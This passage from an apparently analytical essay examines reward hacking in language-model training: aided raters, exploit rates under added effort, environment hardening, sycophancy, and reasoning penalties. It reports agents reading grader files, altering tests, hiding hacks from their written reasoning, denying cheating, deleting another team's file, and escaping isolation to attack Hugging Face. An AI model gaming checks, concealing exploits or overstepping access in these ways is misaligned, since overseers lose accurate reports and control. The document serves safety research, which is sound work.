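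The policy in that experiment could follow the critic's gradients directly, which gave it much more information than a rater's verdict would. The researchers could also retrain the critic on puzzles whose solutions a program can check, but no such check exists for a critic that helps people judge legal advice.

### Whether help brings preference below one half

When raters compare answers, a reward model fitted to their choices favours an exploit as long as more than half of them prefer it. Saunders and colleagues' results on hidden flaws allow a rough estimate of whether critiques can bring that share below half. If raters who find the flaw prefer an honest answer, and raters who miss it prefer the exploit because it looks better, then the share who prefer the exploit equals the share who miss the flaw. Critiques reduced that share from 73 to 55 per cent. The exploit's lead in reward would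 then fall by four-fifths, from 0.99 to 0.20, but training would still favour the exploit.

This estimate is so close to one half that small changes could move it to the other side. The 55 per cent has a standard error of five points. If raters who miss the flaw prefer the exploit only 85 per cent of the time, the critiques reduce the overall preference for the exploit from 62 to 47 per cent, and training discourages the exploit. Invented flaws have the opposite effect. If one in seven of the raters who find the real flaw also believes a false criticism of the honest answer, and so chooses at random, the preference returns to 50 per cent.

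Studies of ordinary comparisons report much better figures. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people working alone agreed with reference labels on 81 per cent of the pairs where one answer was objectively better. Help from language models and retrieved examples raised agreement to 93 per cent on those pairs, and from 76 to 84 per cent on more debatable ones. But these averages don't show whether raters make mistakes on the same pairs. A reward model can average out mistakes scattered across different pairs, but it learns the ones that raters share.

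Majority votes help to distinguish these two cases. In Jain and colleagues' study, the majority of unaided raters misjudged 28.7 per cent of the 280 difficult sentences. In a later experiment with quoted evidence, the majority misjudged 15.5 per cent. Some of the improvement may come from practice, and the raters judged sentences one at a time instead of comparing answers. Still, the results suggest that help corrects nearly half of the majority's errors, and that a policy could exploit the rest if it found them.

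All these figures come from fixed samples. Training the model raised raters' acceptance of wrong outputs by 18 to 24 points in Wen and colleagues' study, while critiques reduced the share of missed flaws by 18 points in Saunders and colleagues' study. The tasks are too different to compare these numbers directly, but training could easily cancel a lead of a few points.

### The missing comparison

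No published study appears to have trained one policy against aided human raters and another against unaided ones for the same number of steps. McAleese and colleagues called this the ideal test of critiques but thought it too expensive. They assumed instead that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy, and warned that critics might introduce consistent new biases that make training worse.

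*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports the closest experiment, though its judge was a fixed model, smaller and weaker than the policy. Reward hacking, measured as a decline in the judge's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, was lower when the policy trained through debate. The policy in training played both debaters, so the critic could improve along with the model it criticised, unlike a critic that developers train once and then give to raters. Whether human raters would benefit in the same way is unknown.

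A direct test with people would start two copies of one policy on the same tasks, chosen so that researchers can verify the answers but raters can't check them quickly. A separate group of raters would compare each copy's answers, and only one group would see critiques. The researchers would fit a reward model to each group's comparisons, train each policy for the same number of steps with the same KL penalty, collect new comparisons on its answers, and repeat. A third group could receive extra time instead of critiques, at equal cost.

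At each stage, both groups would judge wrong answers from both policies. If aided raters accept 30 per cent of wrong answers both before and after policy training, the protection has held. If they accept 60 per cent afterwards, the fixed-sample figure was misleading, and the unaided raters' verdicts on the same answers would help explain the rise. If the unaided raters reject answers that the aided raters accept, the policy has probably learned to exploit the critic. If both groups accept them, it has become more persuasive in general. Training would have to continue well beyond the point where the policy trained on unaided raters' judgments begins to exploit them, to show whether the aid prevents exploitation or only delays it.

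A small version may be feasible. Rating 5,000 comparisons for each of two groups would take about 1,160 hours per round at the 419 seconds per comparison mentioned earlier. Detecting a difference between acceptance rates of 45 and 55 per cent would require each group to judge about 390 wrong answers, which would take 65 hours per group at ten minutes per answer.

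## What trained and deployed models do when exploiting takes more effort

Testers who put obstacles between a finished AI model and an exploit usually find that the model uses the exploit less often. This is consistent with the argument that searching has no downside for a policy, because that argument concerns training, where the policy searches across thousands of separate answers. A finished model works on one task at a time, and within that task effort does have a downside.

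### Effort within a task and search during training

An *agent* is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a command line. Its steps, time and *context* (the amount of text it can take into account at once) are all limited. Searching for a way to cheat uses some of each and may fail.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a task in which an agent must find certain identifiers in a 50-megabyte log file. The honest method takes about eight tool calls. In one run, OpenAI's o3 model listed the contents of the task folder, found a file of answers meant for the grader, and copied them in two calls. If finding that file had taken 20 calls, the honest method would have been quicker, and o3 might not have looked for it.

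In training, this protection can wear off. Suppose one run in a thousand finds the file despite the 20 calls. That run earns full reward, so the update makes every step in it more likely, including the command that opens the file. Later runs can then go straight to the right folder, and the exploit takes two calls again. A developer can avoid this by moving the file for every task, so that each run has to search again. Limiting the number of steps or deducting reward for long answers also makes effort count against an exploit.

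A trained model that reasons before acting can anticipate a penalty it has never received, which a training update cannot do. OpenAI has published reasoning in which a model considers breaking its instructions by running code, concludes that someone inspecting the conversation would see it, and complies. Becker's account of deterrence fits this case well. The same reasoning would favour breaking the rule if the model concluded that nobody would inspect the conversation.

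### Hiding the answer

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) directly measured how models respond when an exploit takes more effort in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. Their agents played text games and had access to a set of simulated files. In one game, Wordle, the player has a few attempts to guess a secret five-letter word. The researchers planted a file containing the word and used software to record every time an agent opened it, so no human or model had to judge whether the agent had cheated.

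The researchers hid the file at six levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the prompt gave the file's location. At the second, the agent had to list the contents of its home folder and pick the file out from several decoys. For the next three levels, they moved the file one folder down, then two, then into a denser set of folders. At the hardest level, they also encrypted the file and put the key in a separate folder. They tested five models, running each one 30 times at each level.

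Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated steadily less often as the difficulty increased. The other two models, Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5, opened the file in every run at the easiest level and in none at the other five.

Effort alone can hardly explain the fall from 100 per cent to zero, because the second level required only one extra command, and file operations didn't count as turns, so an agent could search without losing a guess. The fall probably has more to do with whether the models looked in the folder at all than with how much work they were willing to do. An agent that never lists the folder doesn't learn that there is anything to find. Knowing where the answer is may also make an agent think it has permission to read it.

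It is also weak evidence of how these models behave elsewhere. In a wider test of 12 models on 21 games, Roth and colleagues found that how often a model cheated in one setting did not predict how often it would in another. Kimi K2.5 exploited planted programming errors in 40 per cent of runs and read its opponent's private instructions in 31 per cent. Qwen3.6 Plus exploited the programming errors in half of its runs.

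### Harder games, prohibitions and repeated play

How much effort the honest alternative takes also matters. Roth and colleagues made Wordle harder by cutting the guesses from six to two. They also made two other puzzles harder, one by adding disks to move and the other by shuffling the tiles more. Most models cheated more often as the games got harder. In one Wordle run with two guesses, an agent read the game's source code and saw that if a guess was too short, the program filled in the missing letters from the secret word. The agent planned to exploit this, but then found a file containing the answer and used that instead.

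All five models cheated less when the prompt required them to follow the rules, and even less when it explicitly forbade exploits, but some cheating remained. Pressure to win made little difference, though Claude and Gemini cheated less when the researchers told them that losing would have worse consequences. Nobody has explained why. With only ten runs for each combination of model, game and type of prompt, small differences may be due to chance.

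In a further experiment, three models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones. They often played several games before first opening the answer file, but once they had, they almost always did it again. In its reasoning, Gemini referred to a file it had decrypted in the previous game and considered whether the same approach would work again. Memory therefore had a similar effect to a training update, since the agent searched once and reused what it found. An obstacle that deters an agent in a single game may protect a developer much less if its agents work for days with the same memory.

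Opening a file isn't always cheating. The prompts in the wider test did not forbid agents from looking around, and Roth and colleagues accept that some may have opened files out of curiosity. In other cases, the models acknowledged the rules in their reasoning and then decided to break them.

### Hardening the environment

Thaman's benchmark uses tasks closer to ordinary work. Thirteen models, released between 2024 and 2025, processed data, investigated faults in log files, reconstructed damaged datasets and sped up programs. Every task could be solved honestly. Thaman's software recorded six kinds of exploit, such as reading the grader's files, altering a test or inventing the results of a skipped step.

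Thaman then hardened the environment in four ways. Each measure alone reduced the average share of runs with an exploit from 6.5 per cent to the figure shown.

| Measure | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Randomising file names and intermediate results | 5.2% |
| Verifying each step | 4.4% |
| Restricting access to files | 4.1% |
| Isolating the grader and checking formats strictly | 3.8% |
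| All four | 0.8% |

Together, the four simple measures cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7 per cent in relative terms. Task completion barely changed, falling from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent. Thaman modelled the original environment on common practice in public benchmarks, so it was not unusually weak.

Hardening combined measures that removed exploits with measures that made them take more effort. Restricting access made the grader's answer file unavailable, and o3 then solved the log task honestly. Randomising file names only made some exploits harder. No single measure cut the exploit rate by as much as half, because the models had other exploits available.

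Thaman also made the tasks harder without changing the opportunities for cheating. The harder versions had two to ten times as much data, tighter limits and more hidden checks. A typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12.

| Model | Exploits, standard tasks | Exploits, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
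| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, although the two Claude models' increases are small enough to be chance. Not exploiting easy tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model won't exploit difficult ones. Many of the models presented the exploit as a way to save work. Where Thaman could read their reasoning, the models explicitly justified 72 per cent of exploits. One model planned to change a performance test and called this "simpler and more reliable than rewriting the algorithm".

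Difficulty may not be the only influence on how often models exploit. When Thaman joined tasks into longer chains, exploits rose sharply once the chains reached five steps. The fifth step was the first whose result the agent could not check for itself, so an honest attempt might fail without the agent knowing.

### What further training could change

Both studies tested models whose weights stayed fixed, so an agent that found an exploit was no more likely to use it in the next separate run, and an agent that gave up too early never learned that a longer search would have worked. Training would change both how likely agents are to reuse an exploit and how long they search for one.

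Even when such tests find a low rate of exploits, training may still reinforce them. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 each completed 150 runs across the five harder levels without opening the file. If the true rate was the same at all five levels, each model could still cheat in up to about 2 per cent of runs, or about five successful exploits in a training step of 256 samples. Thaman's hardened environment still had exploits in 0.8 per cent of runs, which would be about two per step if every one earned a reward. In Lyu and colleagues' main experiments, the lowest exposure at which an exploit took off was about two rewarded exploits per step.

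That comparison is rough, because Thaman's 0.8 per cent covers several kinds of exploit and 13 different models. It also leaves out how often models succeed honestly. Models completed 83 per cent of the tasks in the hardened environment, so even an exploit that always worked would score only about 0.17 above average. If they completed 20 per cent, the advantage would be 0.80. Training might therefore reinforce honest work on the standard tasks but the remaining exploits on much harder ones.

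Hardening could also become less effective as models improve. Thaman expects diminishing returns unless developers keep adapting the environment, since more capable models may find subtler exploits. Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that further training against an imperfect monitor can make an agent less safe by teaching it to evade the monitor.

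Researchers can directly test what a model does when exploiting takes more effort by continuing to train it in the hardened environment and tracking how often each exploit occurs. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a framework for this kind of measurement, which separates the training pressures that make a model trait more or less common.

### When user approval gained influence

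The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows what can happen in production when an exploit gets easier to reward. Flattery takes no effort to find, since a model can flatter the user in answer to almost any prompt, and some users like it.

OpenAI suspected that several changes, including the new signal from user feedback, had together weakened the main reward signal that kept flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, and a simple calculation shows how the combination could still tip the balance. Suppose the main signal deducts 0.3 points for flattery and user feedback adds 0.5. If w is the weight on user feedback, flattery earns

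0.5w − 0.3(1 − w).

Flattery loses points while w is below 0.375. At w = 0.30, it loses 0.06. Suppose two changes each raise w by 0.05. Either one alone still leaves a loss of 0.02 and would not cause concern, but together they raise w to 0.40, where flattery gains 0.02 and training favours the exploit. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published an experiment that isolates each change.

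User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, and they appeared to like it. Results from the company's standard behaviour tests also looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

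The trial was not an independent check because it relied on the same kind of judge as the new reward signal. If users reward flattery with a thumbs-up in the training data, they will probably also prefer a flattering model in a trial. A larger trial would have measured that preference more precisely but would not have revealed the problem. The expert testers were more useful because they judged the model by different standards.

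In its first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user who is told that a bad plan is brilliant may give a thumbs-up immediately and regret it a month later. More careful raters would help only if they considered those later effects. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process, and said it would treat such problems as grounds for blocking a release even when user trials go well.

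### Penalising what a model writes

A penalty can also change how an exploit looks without removing it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) gives an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in this reasoning. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also accidentally affected the written reasoning.

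Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that Google did not use in any production model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning increased from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who monitored only the hacking-related terms would have concluded that the penalty was working.

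A rough calculation suggests that the penalty achieved little. If the signs in the solutions reflect the true number of hacks, there were about 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46, while those it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. The 61 per cent decline therefore seems to have come mostly from the model talking less about hacking.

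In a similar run in Google's analysis, where the penalty was applied without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking at about the same rate throughout. The penalty therefore probably caused the decline, but two small runs cannot show how large the effect would be in another model.

The penalty hid the exploit from developers. A hacked solution could still earn a reward, so training discouraged the policy only from writing about the hack. Controlled experiments with detectors have also produced exploits that were harder to recognise, but here the developers had not intended to train against the reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a similar result with a KL penalty, where the model still learned to hack while its written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem.

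This matters for human raters who use a model's reasoning to decide whether to trust its answer. If they mark down answers that are labeled as guesses in the reasoning, they may get fewer guesses or the same guesses with more confident reasoning. To find out which has happened, a developer has to check the answers with a method the policy was not trained against.

### Why some models cheat more than others

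Models with the same opportunity to cheat can do so at very different rates. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests that includes how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan gave twenty models the same 25 scenarios. Cheating included tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeated its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent, for example, freed up storage space by deleting a large file that another team was using. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the full range of results. The last column of the table converts each rate into the number of attempts in a training step of 256 samples.

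| Model | Runs with cheating | Attempts per 256 samples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | 36 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 48 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 130 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 161 |

Every model faced the same scenarios, so the availability of exploits can't explain a nearly 80-fold difference. The models differ in their disposition to cheat, their ability to notice an exploit, and their ability to do the task honestly, and the tests do not separate these causes. The confidence intervals are also wide (1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5), so small differences in rank mean little.

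The more often a model attempts exploits, the better its judge has to be. If a developer trained the models at the two ends of the table further on tasks like these, the judge would have to accept exploits from Gemini 3.8 Flash about 80 times less often than from the other model to reward the same number at the start. Choosing or training a starting policy that seldom cheats may therefore protect a developer more than a better judge would. This advantage lasts only while the attempt rate stays low, and each rewarded exploit tends to raise it.

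Earlier training seems to be one source of these dispositions. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mostly on imitating examples, used exploits in 0.6 per cent of runs, compared with 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose later training used only reinforcement learning. The gap appeared in all four families of tasks, but the models also differ in other parts of their training, so the comparison doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused it.

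A low exploit rate can also depend on how the test is set up. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent did so after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent of the agents that saw it still cheated. On a new problem, 70 per cent of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen none. When agents share their work, only one of them has to put in the effort to find an exploit.

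Tests on other kinds of task have found less restraint. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a trial by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked.

Agents have sometimes cheated even when it took a lot of work. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym broke out of an environment meant to keep them offline and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. The isolation made cheating much harder than opening a file in a nearby folder, but these agents kept trying.
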